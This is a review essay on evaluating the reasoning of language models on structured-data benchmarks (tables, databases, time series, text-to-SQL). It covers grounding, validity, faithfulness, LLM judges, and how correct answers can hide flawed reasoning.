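# Judging reasoning quality, not just final accuracy, in language-model benchmarks for structured data

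## What is there to grade besides the final answer?

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the responses. Many benchmarks concern structured data, which has an explicit layout. A table has rows and columns, a relational database links several tables through keys, a time series holds measurements in time order, and a knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as a company and the city of its headquarters.

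Most of these benchmarks score only the final answer. They usually report answer accuracy, the share of questions whose final answer matches the reference answer (the answer or query that the benchmark's makers treat as correct). Models usually write out some reasoning too, and that reasoning can be wrong even when the answer is right. *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 277 papers, describes the assessment of explanations and reasoning as underexplored.

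### What goes in and what comes out

A language model reads a sequence of word fragments called tokens, so a table has to be converted into a sequence first. The simplest way is to write it out as text, in Markdown (where vertical bars separate the cells) or in HTML, the markup language of web pages. A time series can be written the same way, as a column of dates beside a column of values. Other systems show the model a picture of the table, load it into a database for the model to query, or turn it into a graph with cells as nodes. Zhou and colleagues see no single best text format across models and datasets. Whatever the format, the model has to work out which headers apply to each number, for example that 35 is the revenue for February.

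What a model produces depends on the set-up. *TReB* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 26 kinds of task, runs models in several modes. In the simplest, the model gets the whole table as text and reasons in prose. In the programming mode, it gets only a description of the columns and writes code. The code's output counts as the answer, and code that crashes scores zero. In an interleaved mode, the model gets the file's location and can alternate between prose and code, reading each result before continuing. Among the open models tested, which had 7 to 72 billion parameters, the interleaved mode generally did best and prose did worst where the task needed exact calculation.

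A model's response can contain an answer, a program or database query, and a rationale, which is the reasoning the model writes out with its answer. A grader can assess any of these.

### Two regions, two months

A small example shows what a grader might find there.

| Region | Month | Revenue | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | January | 40 | 8 |
| North | February | 35 | 7 |
| South | January | 30 | 6 |
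| South | February | 20 | 4 |

The question is which region had more revenue over the two months. The reference answer is North, with 75 against 50. Suppose a model adds up units sold instead of revenue. It gets 15 for North (8 + 7) and 10 for South (6 + 4), so it answers "North" and receives full marks without having used the revenue column.

Factual grounding is whether the supplied data support the facts stated in a rationale. This rationale is grounded, since all four unit figures are in the table. Its last step, however, fails on inference validity, which is whether each step follows from the stated premises, true or not. "More units" does not entail "more revenue" without information about prices. Every unit in this table brought in 5, so the rationale could have justified the step by first working out the price, but it didn't. If South's units had sold for 10 each, South's revenue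 would have been 100, and the same reasoning would have produced the wrong answer.

If the model had instead written that North's *revenue* was 8 and 7, the rationale would misstate the table, but everything after that statement would follow from it. That is a failure of grounding with valid inference. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, make the same distinction using the sentence "Albert Einstein died in 1965". The sentence is ungrounded if the question gave the true year, 1955. It is invalid if earlier steps had established that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76. A grader needs the source data to catch the grounding error, but only the preceding steps to catch the invalid inference.

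Conclusion consistency is whether the rationale's conclusion matches the model's final answer. A model might add up the revenue correctly, conclude that North is ahead, and then answer "South". It might also add incorrectly, conclude that South is ahead, and answer "North", which would be marked correct. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) treat this requirement as part of validity, for which each step must be correct and consistent with the other steps and the final conclusion. Conclusion consistency is worth grading separately because a grader can check it without looking at the table.

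All of these checks compare text with other text or with data, so they don't test whether a rationale is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the model's answer. A model might write out the revenue sums correctly, 75 against 50, but choose North because it was in the first row. Its rationale would be grounded, valid and consistent, but unfaithful. The rationale about units may be faithful, since the model may have used the bad method it describes.

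Finally, plausibility is whether a rationale looks convincing to a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) took the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness from earlier work and argued that researchers kept conflating the two. They argued mainly that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model's inner process, because anyone who understood the process that well would not need the explanation. So when people rate explanations, they are rating plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They also wanted faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails, and a strict yes-or-no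 standard would reject them all. Tests of faithfulness generally use interventions, which are deliberate changes to the data or the reasoning, to see how the answer responds.

The most common meaning of "faithfulness" that Lee and Hockenmaier found is consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is the same as grounding and validity. This usage goes back at least to the first automatic scores for rationales. In *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) used "faithfulness" for a measure of how closely each step resembles some sentence of the problem, while conceding that "we simply do not know" how often stated steps support the answer. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) still grades faithfulness, along with utility, coherence and factuality, each from 1 to 5. A high "faithfulness" score in a results table may therefore mean only that the model stuck to its source.

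### Right answers and sound rationales

A rationale is sound if its facts are grounded and its steps lead validly to a conclusion about the question asked. A sound or unsound rationale can come with a correct or incorrect answer, which gives four cases.

| | Rationale sound | Rationale unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | *a*: adds revenue, 75 against 50; answers North | *b*: adds units, 15 against 10; answers North |
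| **Answer wrong** | *c*: adds revenue, 75 against 50; enters South by mistake | *d*: misreads North's February revenue as 5, gets 45 against 50; answers South |

Answer accuracy is (*a* + *b*) divided by the sum of all four, so it doesn't distinguish *a* from *b*. The share of correct answers with a sound rationale is *a* / (*a* + *b*), and it can rank models differently. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, 60 of them with sound rationales, and another answers 75 correctly, 72 of them with sound rationales. The first model has higher accuracy (80% versus 75%) but a lower share of correct answers with sound rationales (75% versus 96%). Neither figure is enough alone, because a model that answered only one question correctly, with a sound rationale, would have a share of 100%.

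In case *c*, sound reasoning leads to an answer that is marked wrong. This can happen through a slip like the one in the table, or because the benchmark has a wrong reference answer, an ambiguous question or a marking rule that rejects a correct response. Case *b*, a correct answer with invalid reasoning, is the one that inflates accuracy, and it can be common, at least in mathematics. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a study in which such answers reached 51.8% on a set of olympiad-level problems.

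Soundness as defined here is all or nothing, so one wrong step makes even a long rationale unsound. For this reason, Nwadike and colleagues propose reporting two numbers. The step validity rate is the fraction of steps in each response that pass a check, averaged over responses. The verified solution rate is the fraction of responses in which every step passes. The rationale about units has four steps (two sums, a comparison and a conclusion). Three of them pass, so it contributes 0.75 to the first number and 0 to the second. The step validity rate is more forgiving but easier to inflate, since a model can raise it by padding a rationale with trivial true statements.

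### Marking the answer

Even sorting answers into the rows of that table takes some work, because a program or a person has to decide whether each answer matches the reference. For short answers the traditional rule is exact match, which compares the two strings character by character. This rule can reject correct answers. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "Jan 1" and "01-01", which are the same date but don't match. Benchmark makers respond by converting answers to a standard form before comparing them, but different teams convert differently, so scores from two systems may not be comparable. For database queries the usual measure is execution accuracy, the share of generated queries that return the same result as the reference query on a test database.

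Exact match does not work for longer answers, so many researchers turned to text-overlap scores borrowed from machine translation and summarisation. Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, tested whether such scores can tell a right answer about a table from a wrong one. They took 350 questions from TQA-Bench, a benchmark over several linked tables, and had a model answer each from a single row. They left the row intact for half the questions and, for the other half, replaced the crucial value with another from the same column, so that the model wrote a fluent, realistic but false answer. Human checkers confirmed that about 94% of the answers intended to be right were right and 98% of those intended to be wrong were wrong.

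They then scored everything with SacreBLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of meaning. On both measures, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped so much that Wolff and Hulsebos could not use them to tell the answers apart. They give examples from another table benchmark. One question asks for the population of a city, and the reference answer is 1,375. A correct full-sentence answer got a BERTScore of 0.83, and an answer of 45,000 got 0.81. On a question about the age of a football team, the wrong answer scored higher than the right one on both measures. The reference is a few characters long and the response is a sentence or a paragraph, so nearly all of the text being scored is wording around the number.

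An LLM judge, a language model used to grade another model's output, did far better. Wolff and Hulsebos gave a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 the question, the response and the reference answer, and asked whether the two answers matched. It accepted 95.8% of the right answers and rejected 99.2% of the wrong ones. These were all lookups of a single cell, but they then used the same judge to grade averages and correlations, where two correct answers can differ because of rounding. Li and colleagues had their judge award 0 to 10 points, so that a response with half of a requested list earns partial credit. On a 5% sample, the judge's scores had a correlation above 0.85 with human scores.

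Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade because the model only has to pick a letter, but the format puts the correct answer in the prompt. Wolff and Hulsebos had the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answer TQA-Bench questions in its own words instead, using tables of about 8,000 tokens. It got 8% of the averages and 6% of the subtractions right, about 30 and 60 percentage points lower than on the benchmark's multiple-choice test. Part of the gap may be because they also reworded some of the questions. The scores also come from a small, older model, so they don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 can work with tables.

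Still, independent evidence suggests that the multiple-choice format itself gives answers away. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with ten options, where guessing would score 10%, and 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA. None of their benchmarks consists of tables, but the weakness comes from the options and would carry over wherever wrong options differ systematically from right ones. The revenue question has a cruder version of the problem, since guessing between its two regions is right half the time.

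Their remedy is to withhold the options and have a second model, the matcher, compare the free answer with the reference. On mathematics problems, where a rule-based program could supply the true marks, they measured each grading method's agreement with those marks using Scott's π, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Multiple choice reached only 0.26. The large model DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference and 0.98 when it had one, and a matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. The method needs questions with one correct answer, so they discarded more than half of the natural-language questions they started with. They did not test whether a model could get undeserved marks from the matcher by being vague or by offering several answers at once.

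### The case for answer accuracy

Benchmarks should still score answers, but they should do it properly. Answer accuracy then has advantages that no score for reasoning can yet match. For example, *DABstep* (2025), a benchmark for models that carry out multi-step data analysis, includes only questions with short factual answers, such as a number or a list of items. This excludes open-ended tasks, but it lets a fixed program mark the answers without relying on a language model's judgment. The program allows for differences in format, such as "42", "forty-two" and "42.00".

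Grading only the final answer also takes less work, since an answer needs one judgement where a rationale of twenty steps needs twenty. Chandak and colleagues found that marking free answers cost no more than multiple choice, even with a language model as matcher, partly because models write more when they have options to consider. Disputes are easy to settle. Anyone who doubts that North took 75 can add 40 and 35, whereas two competent graders may disagree about whether a rationale left out a necessary step. The measure treats models the same way whether they write prose, write code or show no working, and it does not reward fluent explanation.

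A defender of answer accuracy can also argue that bad reasoning eventually produces wrong answers. Comparing units works only while prices are equal, so a model that relies on it will lose marks on a large enough set of varied tables, and nobody will need to read its rationales. This is a good argument, and its strength depends on the benchmark's tables. If prices vary enough to reverse the ranking of the regions, the shortcut gives wrong answers and accuracy falls. But if every table is like the one above, with each unit bringing in 5, a model can score 100% without ever reading the revenue column.

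## How can a correct answer hide wrong reasoning?

A model that compares units sold instead of revenue still names the right region if every unit sells for the same price. A model can also guess correctly, recall a fact from its training instead of reading the table, infer the answer from the wording of the question, or make a mistake that happens not to affect the result.

### Guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of yes/no questions and guesses the rest. Half of its guesses are right, which adds 20 points, so it scores 80%. A quarter of its correct answers (20 of 80) are guesses. In general, a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and picks at random among *m* options for the others has an expected accuracy of

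*A* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*

and guesses make up (1 − *k*)/(*mA*) of its correct answers. With four options the same model would score 70%, and one in seven of its correct answers would be a guess. The share climbs quickly for weaker models. One that knows only 20% of the answers to yes/no questions scores 60%, and two-thirds of its correct answers are guesses.

Solving the formula for *k* gives *k* = (*mA* − 1)/(*m* − 1), the estimated share of questions a model answers without guessing. A score of 80% on yes/no questions implies a share of 60%. This correction assumes that every guess is random across all the options. A model that can rule out one option, or that picks the more common answer more often, guesses correctly more often than the formula assumes. The correction applies only to the total score, so it can't identify which correct answers were guesses.

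Open-ended questions make guessing harder but don't prevent it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) describes solutions to hard science and mathematics problems in which a model proposes a plausible answer, often from memory, and checks only that it fits the stated conditions, without ruling out alternatives. One model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before trying a candidate. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur et al., 2026) uses "lucky guess" more broadly, for any correct answer with wrong reasoning, whether or not the model picked at random.

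### Recalling facts instead of reading the table

Many table benchmarks use real people, places and companies. A model may have learned facts about them in training, so it could answer a question about a country's capital from memory rather than from the table.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tried to separate the two with ContraTable, a benchmark that pairs a real football database with an altered copy. The copy has the same tables, columns and links, but they swapped values among countries, clubs and players, so a country may have another country's capital and a club may have another club's stadium. They also slightly shifted numbers and dates, such as players' heights and dates of birth. They told the models to use only the supplied tables, and the correct answer is always the one that follows from them.

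The benchmark has 214 questions, each with one version per database. At the first of three levels (61 questions), the answer is in one row of one table. At the second (79 questions), the model has to follow links between tables, for example from a player to the player's country of citizenship. At the third (74 questions), it has to work out which rows matter by putting transfers in date order, counting rows or comparing values. The models saw a limited number of rows, always including the ones they needed, and gave a short answer with a brief explanation.

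Wang and Liu tested ten models. The table gives accuracy on the real database and then on the altered one for four of them.

| Model | Level 1: one table | Level 2: linked tables | Level 3: linked tables with ordering, counting or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100% → 100% | 94.9% → 84.8% | 77.0% → 58.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4% → 100% | 94.9% → 88.6% | 94.6% → 89.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4% → 96.7% | 89.9% → 69.6% | 66.2% → 55.4% |
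| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5% → 68.9% | 78.5% → 35.4% | 40.5% → 31.1% |

For GPT-5.4-Mini, the gap between the two databases rises from 0 to 10.13 to 18.92 points. Wang and Liu conclude that models fall back on familiar knowledge more often as the reasoning gets harder. If so, they probably do the same on the real database, where answers from memory match the table and count as correct.

However, GPT-5.4-Mini is the only one of the ten models whose gap widens at both steps. In six others, the gap is larger for linked tables than for single lookups but shrinks at the third level. Wang and Liu point out that weaker models get so many of the hardest questions wrong on the real database that they have little accuracy left to lose. That fits Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite still got 94.6% of those questions right on the real database, and its gap didn't grow either. The results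 are better evidence that following links between tables encourages recall than that recall keeps increasing with difficulty.

The benchmark is also small. At the third level, GPT-5.4-Mini's gap is the difference between 57 and 43 correct answers out of 74. GPT-4o, the LLM judge, gave one mark for the answer and explanation together, so the scores don't show how many correct answers came with a bad explanation. Wang and Liu have not yet asked the questions without tables to check whether the models know the real facts, so some of the gap could come from ordinary mistakes. They read the explanations for answers that changed and found that many appealed to real-world knowledge, but they give no count.

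A simpler check would be to ask a model which cells support its answer. In *ViTaB-A*, a 2026 benchmark that tests this, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL answered 61.16% of questions correctly but identified the supporting cells only 27.30% of the time. That average includes 45.40% for images of tables and 1.00% for tables in JSON, a text format without visible rows and columns. Much of the shortfall may therefore come from trouble naming a cell's position, so a low score is weak evidence that the answer came from memory.

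### Cues in the question

A model can also score well without reading the table or knowing the facts if the wording of the question hints at the answer. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) found this when they used RoBERTa, an earlier language model, to judge whether a fact box from Wikipedia supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. A model trained on the statements alone chose the right label for 60.48% of them, where random guessing would be right a third of the time. Access to the tables raised accuracy only to 74.88%. The people who write such statements leave patterns that a model can learn, such as using more negations in false statements.

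RoBERTa wrote no rationale, so Gupta and colleagues inferred which evidence it used by deleting table rows and seeing whether its label changed. They compared these rows with the ones that human annotators had marked as relevant. The model correctly labelled 70% of 4,600 statements that the table either supported or contradicted. It used all the relevant rows for 21% of the statements and some of them for another 12%. For the other 37%, more than half of those it labelled correctly, it relied only on irrelevant rows or on no rows at all. The method can miss evidence that appears in two rows, since deleting either one leaves the other in place.

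Deleting the relevant rows gave a similar result. Without those rows, the correct label is "leaves it open", but on average the model kept or reversed more than three-quarters of its "supports" and "contradicts" labels.

Gupta and colleagues also had annotators edit tables so that true statements became false and false ones became true. Accuracy fell from 71.99% to 44.01%. To separate the effect of wording cues from that of memory, they looked at pairs in which the model was right about the original table and wrong about the edited one. In 33.12% of all pairs, the model failed this way and the statement-only model was right about the original, so wording alone could have produced the correct label. In another 11.79%, the model failed this way but the statement-only model was wrong about the original, and they attribute these failures to knowledge from RoBERTa's earlier training.

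Gupta and colleagues had trained RoBERTa on examples from the same dataset, so it could learn how the statements were worded. Researchers usually test current language models without such training, but a recent study of time series shows that a question can still be answerable without the data.

### Changing the series under a fixed question

*Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tests four systems specialised for questions about time series. TimeOmni-1 and Time-MQA receive the numbers as text, TimeOmni-VL receives them as an image, and ChatTS encodes them with a dedicated component. All four build on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Specialisation raises scores. On one of its own tests, TimeOmni-1 reaches 88.50%, compared with 41.00% for its base model.

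Chen and colleagues collected 2,600 items from public sources for their benchmark, COMMON-TSQA. The items cover forecasting, anomaly detection, pattern recognition, comparing several series, diagnosing causes and choosing an action. They ran each item in its original form and then under six interventions on the numbers, leaving the question, options and reference answer unchanged. The table lists the interventions, with TimeOmni-VL's accuracy on pattern recognition as an example.

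| Condition | What the system receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The real series | 58.35% |
| Shuffle | The same values in random order | 50.40% |
| Flat | The series' mean, repeated | 18.62% |
| Noise | Random values based on the same mean and spread | 51.20% |
| Swap | A comparable series from another item | 56.02% |
| Answer-only | No series | 58.91% |
| Zero | Zeros | 19.42% |

TimeOmni-VL did about as well without the series as with it, yet removing the series changed 47.95% of its answers. Of all its answers, 19.69% went from right to wrong and 20.38% from wrong to right, so these changes nearly cancelled out. The remaining changes were from one wrong answer to another. ChatTS behaved similarly, with accuracies of 59.91% and 59.23% in the two conditions and changes in 30.50% of its answers. The series affected what these systems answered without making them more accurate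 overall. It did improve accuracy on other tasks. For instance, TimeOmni-VL's accuracy at comparing series fell from 53.00% to 35.59% without the data.

In anomaly detection, the system only has to label a series as normal or anomalous. Without the series, each system gave the same label to every item. Three always chose "normal" and scored 45.61%, while ChatTS always chose "anomalous" and scored 54.39%, because that is the share of series that contain an anomaly. With the real series, the four systems scored between 60.70% and 70.88%, so the weakest did only about 6 points better than always answering "anomalous".

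One of Chen and colleagues' interventions, replacing each history with its mean, lowered TimeOmni-1's forecasting error from 1.739 to 1.321, even though it removed all information about trends and cycles. Given a flat history, the systems forecast values closer to that mean, which is a safe prediction for many series.

Low scores under an intervention can also mislead, because changing the data can change the correct answer. If a question asks which of two series has the larger range and both series are made flat, both ranges become zero and the correct answer is a tie. A system that answers "tie" has read the data correctly but is marked wrong against the original answer. Chen and colleagues therefore recomputed the answers to the comparison questions whose new answer was certain. Across the altered series, TimeOmni-1's accuracy rose from 41.55% under the original answers to 72.80% under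 the recomputed ones, and TimeOmni-VL's rose from 39.01% to 74.44%. Where the correct answer had changed, three of the systems gave the new answer about 80% of the time, and Time-MQA did so about half the time.

These are the study's best signs that the systems use the numbers, but about 70% of the changed answers come from the Flat and Zero conditions, which are easy because every value in a series is the same. Swap is harder because the system has to read a different real series. In that condition, the systems gave the new correct answer between 45% and 67% of the time, and the old one between 16% and 27%. Some of the old answers may be coincidence, since a system that misreads the new series has few other answers to choose from.

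### Errors that do not change the answer

A model may use the right data, misread some of it and still answer correctly. If it reads North's January revenue as 42 instead of 40, it still correctly ranks North ahead.

*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often responses cite a wrong value or leave out data that the question requires. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, looked for these errors with access to the reference answer, and a manual check put its accuracy at 92.67%. On WTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, 14.04% of Qwen3-8B's responses contained an error, and 46.89% of those still had the right answer. Responses with both an error and the right answer were therefore 6.6% of the total. Since 77.14% of all responses were correct, these figures imply that about 8.5% of the correct ones contained an error.

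The same calculation gives 2.8% for gpt-oss-20b and 25.6% for Llama4-Scout, the only one of the three that isn't a reasoning model. The figure also varies with the type of question. For Qwen3-8B, it is 30.2% on FinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports. On SciTab, where the model judges whether a table supports a scientific claim, 65.57% of Qwen3-8B's responses with errors still reached the correct answer. In this kind of task, a number can be quite wrong without changing the verdict.

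These rates exclude invalid inferences, so if the judge's labels are right, the share of correct answers with some flaw must be at least as high. The judge may also have missed more errors behind correct answers than behind wrong ones, because it has less reason to recheck the table when an answer matches the reference.

Models also correct some of their own errors. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that grades individual reasoning steps over supplied text, includes responses in which a later step repairs the conclusion but the earlier mistake remains. In other responses, the model replaces the supplied text with remembered facts that happen to lead to the same answer. Models trained to reason at length seem to recover more often, at least in mathematics. Nyandwi and colleagues examined responses with at least one detected failure on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Models with this training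 still reached the correct answer in 40.8% of these responses, compared with 17.8% for models without it. A grader who fails every rationale that contains a wrong step would also fail those in which the model corrected its mistake, even though finding and fixing mistakes is part of reasoning well.

### An audit of time-series rationales

Chen and colleagues also examined the rationales that TimeOmni-1 and TimeOmni-VL wrote about the original series. Their LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not see the reference answers. It split each rationale into claims about the series, such as its maximum or its trend, then checked them against the numbers. The data supported 49.4% of TimeOmni-1's claims and 50.1% of TimeOmni-VL's. The rest contradicted the data or could not be verified.

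The judge then graded each rationale as a whole. These are the pass rates:

| Criterion | TimeOmni-1 | TimeOmni-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Factual grounding | 2.1% | 11.2% |
| Inference validity | 27.3% | 34.3% |
| Conclusion consistency | 64.0% | 92.2% |

The grounding rates are so low partly because the criterion is strict. It applies to all of a rationale's premises together, so one bad premise can make an otherwise accurate rationale fail. If half of all claims are supported and each rationale makes five independent claims, only about 3% of rationales will have all five supported. A pass rate of 2.1% is therefore compatible with about half of the claims being supported. To pass on inference validity, a rationale needed every key step that the judge could assess to be valid.

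In one case, TimeOmni-1 had to decide which of two series had the larger amplitude, defined as the maximum minus the minimum. It correctly calculated 14 for the first and about 7.29 for the second, but then wrote that the second was larger and answered accordingly. In another case, about the height of recurring peaks, the rationale settled on the correct option, A, but the system answered B.

The audit covers all responses, including those with wrong answers, so its pass rates don't describe correct answers alone. The grounding figures still allow a rough inference about them. Outside forecasting, both systems answered a little over half of the questions correctly, and far fewer of their rationales were grounded. Even if every grounded rationale accompanied a correct answer, most correct answers would still have had ungrounded rationales. Both systems build on 7-billion-parameter models,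 and the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better.

To check the judge, a human annotator labelled 240 claims and 100 rationales without knowing the judge's labels, the reference answers or which system had produced the text. The annotator and the judge agreed on 95.8% of the claims. For the rationales, they agreed on grounding in 98.0% of cases, consistency in 94.0% and validity in 89.0%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.837 for validity to 0.969 for grounding. The judge's mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain the low pass rates.

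### How often correct answers have flawed reasoning behind them

The share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning is easy to confuse with the share of responses with flawed reasoning that still reach a correct answer, which can be far higher. For Qwen3-8B on Wikipedia tables, 8.5% of correct answers rest on flawed reasoning, while 46.89% of responses with flawed reasoning are correct. *GRACE* gives only the second figure, 49.5%.

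In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) measured how often correct answers to database questions come from faulty queries, which can return the right result by accident. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write queries for 100 questions from BIRD, a benchmark of realistic databases, using three different prompts. A program then compared each query's operations with those of the reference query, looking for problems such as missing filters or wrong groupings. Among the correct answers, 11 of 20, 13 of 22 and 11 of 24 failed this check under the three prompts. These rates are very uncertain because there were so few correct answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the first rate runs from 31.5% to 76.9%. The true rates are probably lower, because the program also fails some queries that are equivalent to the reference but written differently.

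A business may prescribe how to reach a figure. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) covers 30 responses to finance questions, all of which would look complete and plausible to someone who saw only the answer. Half used a table other than the company's designated source, and 27 skipped the required breakdown of the result. In one example, the headline revenue was within about 0.3% of the reference. Some of these responses may have been logically sound but still broken the company's rules. That matters to the company, but it is a different fault from invalid reasoning.

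Evidence about stronger models comes from science and mathematics. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 very hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. The researchers recorded the first false step whether or not the answer depended on it, so some of these solutions may still contain a valid argument. Even experts find such errors difficult to judge. Physicists and a pair of language models, working separately, agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79.3% of the time, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24.

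Ren and colleagues looked instead for shortcuts that replace the reasoning a problem is meant to test. They report that an automatic detector flagged shortcuts in between 8.2% and 44.1% of frontier models' correct answers, with 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 11.0% for Kimi-K3. They call these rates lower bounds because the detector missed 39% of the shortcuts in a set of 300 solutions labelled by experts. But it also flagged solutions that the experts had accepted, and its overall rate on that set (32.4%) was close to the experts' (35.2%), so the reported rates could be too high or too low.

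Some of these shortcuts are valid reasoning. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size from the sixth root of that number, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model searched for the primes instead of using the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so checking the product proves the answer is right.

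*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, a 2025 paper, reports results on 32 mathematics questions chosen because a weaker model had answered them correctly only through flawed reasoning. The reasoning was also flawed in 4 of GPT-5-thinking's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Stronger models can therefore reach correct answers through flawed reasoning too, but these rates are higher than they would be on an ordinary test because of how the questions were chosen.

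| Source | Questions | Model | What counts as a flaw | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Wikipedia tables | gpt-oss-20b | Misread or omitted data | 2.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Wikipedia tables | Qwen3-8B | Misread or omitted data | 8.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | Financial reports | Qwen3-8B | Misread or omitted data | 30.2% |
| Dutta and Moharir | Databases | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Query fails a comparison with the reference query | 45.8% to 59.1% |
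| Yeadon and colleagues | Hard physics | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any false step | 15.6% |
| Ren and colleagues | Hard science and mathematics | GPT-5.5 | Shortcut in place of the intended reasoning | 21.0% |

The definitions differ so much that the rows can't be used to rank the models. The evidence on tabular data also comes from small models, and the evidence on frontier models comes from other subjects, so the rate for the strongest models of late 2026 on structured data is still unknown. The rate probably depends on difficulty. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to common mathematics problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely hard expert questions. If tabular data follows the same pattern, a low rate on an easy benchmark would be weak evidence of a low rate on a hard one.

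## When does a database query return the right result for the wrong reason?

Text-to-SQL is the task of translating a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for relational databases. A query specifies which tables to use, which rows to keep and what to calculate, so it is the model's reasoning in a form that a computer can run. For example, a model that compares units instead of revenue would rank the regions by `SUM(units)` rather than `SUM(revenue)`. A grader can run that query on a second table, where prices differ, and see it fail, which isn't directly possible with reasoning written in prose.

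Most text-to-SQL benchmarks stop at execution accuracy, which compares results on a single test database. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SPOTIT*, write the rule for a generated query *P*, a reference query *Q* and a test database *D* as

EX(*P*, *Q*, *D*) = 1 if *P*(*D*) and *Q*(*D*) contain the same rows, and 0 otherwise.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose a company's staff table has one row for each project that an employee works on.

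| Employee | Department | Salary | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sales | 62,000 | Atlas |
| Ben | Sales | 55,000 | Atlas |
| Cara | Legal | 48,000 | Atlas |

The question is how many people in Sales earn more than 50,000. A correct query is:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT employee) FROM staff
WHERE department = 'Sales' AND salary > 50000
```

DISTINCT makes the query count each person once, however many rows that person has. Suppose one model leaves out DISTINCT and another leaves out the salary condition. Both faulty queries return 2 on this table, as the correct query does, so both get full marks. Each of the last two columns in the table below shows the results after adding one row to the original data.

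| Query | Original table | Plus Ben, Sales, 55,000, Birch | Plus Dev, Sales, 41,000, Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Without DISTINCT | 2 | **3** | 2 |
| Without the salary condition | 2 | 2 | **3** |

Each new row exposes one mistake and leaves the other hidden, so a test database needs a suitable row for every mistake a model might make. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also uses the example of a missing salary condition, and points out that sparse databases are especially bad because many wrong queries return nothing on them, which matches any reference query that also returns nothing. *The Stochastic Shift* (Alrashed, Özcan and colleagues, 2026) found a generated query that was missing DISTINCT but passed because the test database had no duplicates.

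Even when the data contains duplicates, the marking rule may hide the mistake. BIRD, the benchmark of realistic databases, compares results as sets, so it ignores repeated rows. If the question had asked for a list of names, a query returning Ana, Ben and Ben would still match one returning Ana and Ben. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that generates test databases and lets users decide whether repeated rows matter.

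Execution accuracy also rejects some correct queries. If the question asks for names and salaries, a query that returns the salary column first fails because (62,000, Ana) doesn't match (Ana, 62,000). Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found seven questions in Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark with very complex queries, where an answer passes only if the query strips out quotation marks, even though the questions don't mention this requirement.

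One remedy is to score the same results at several levels of strictness. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (2026) uses three levels, and the differences between the scores show how many queries fail only because of column order and how many only because they return valid extra information. This helps identify correct queries that were marked wrong, but it doesn't catch wrong queries that pass.

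### Accidental programs before text-to-SQL

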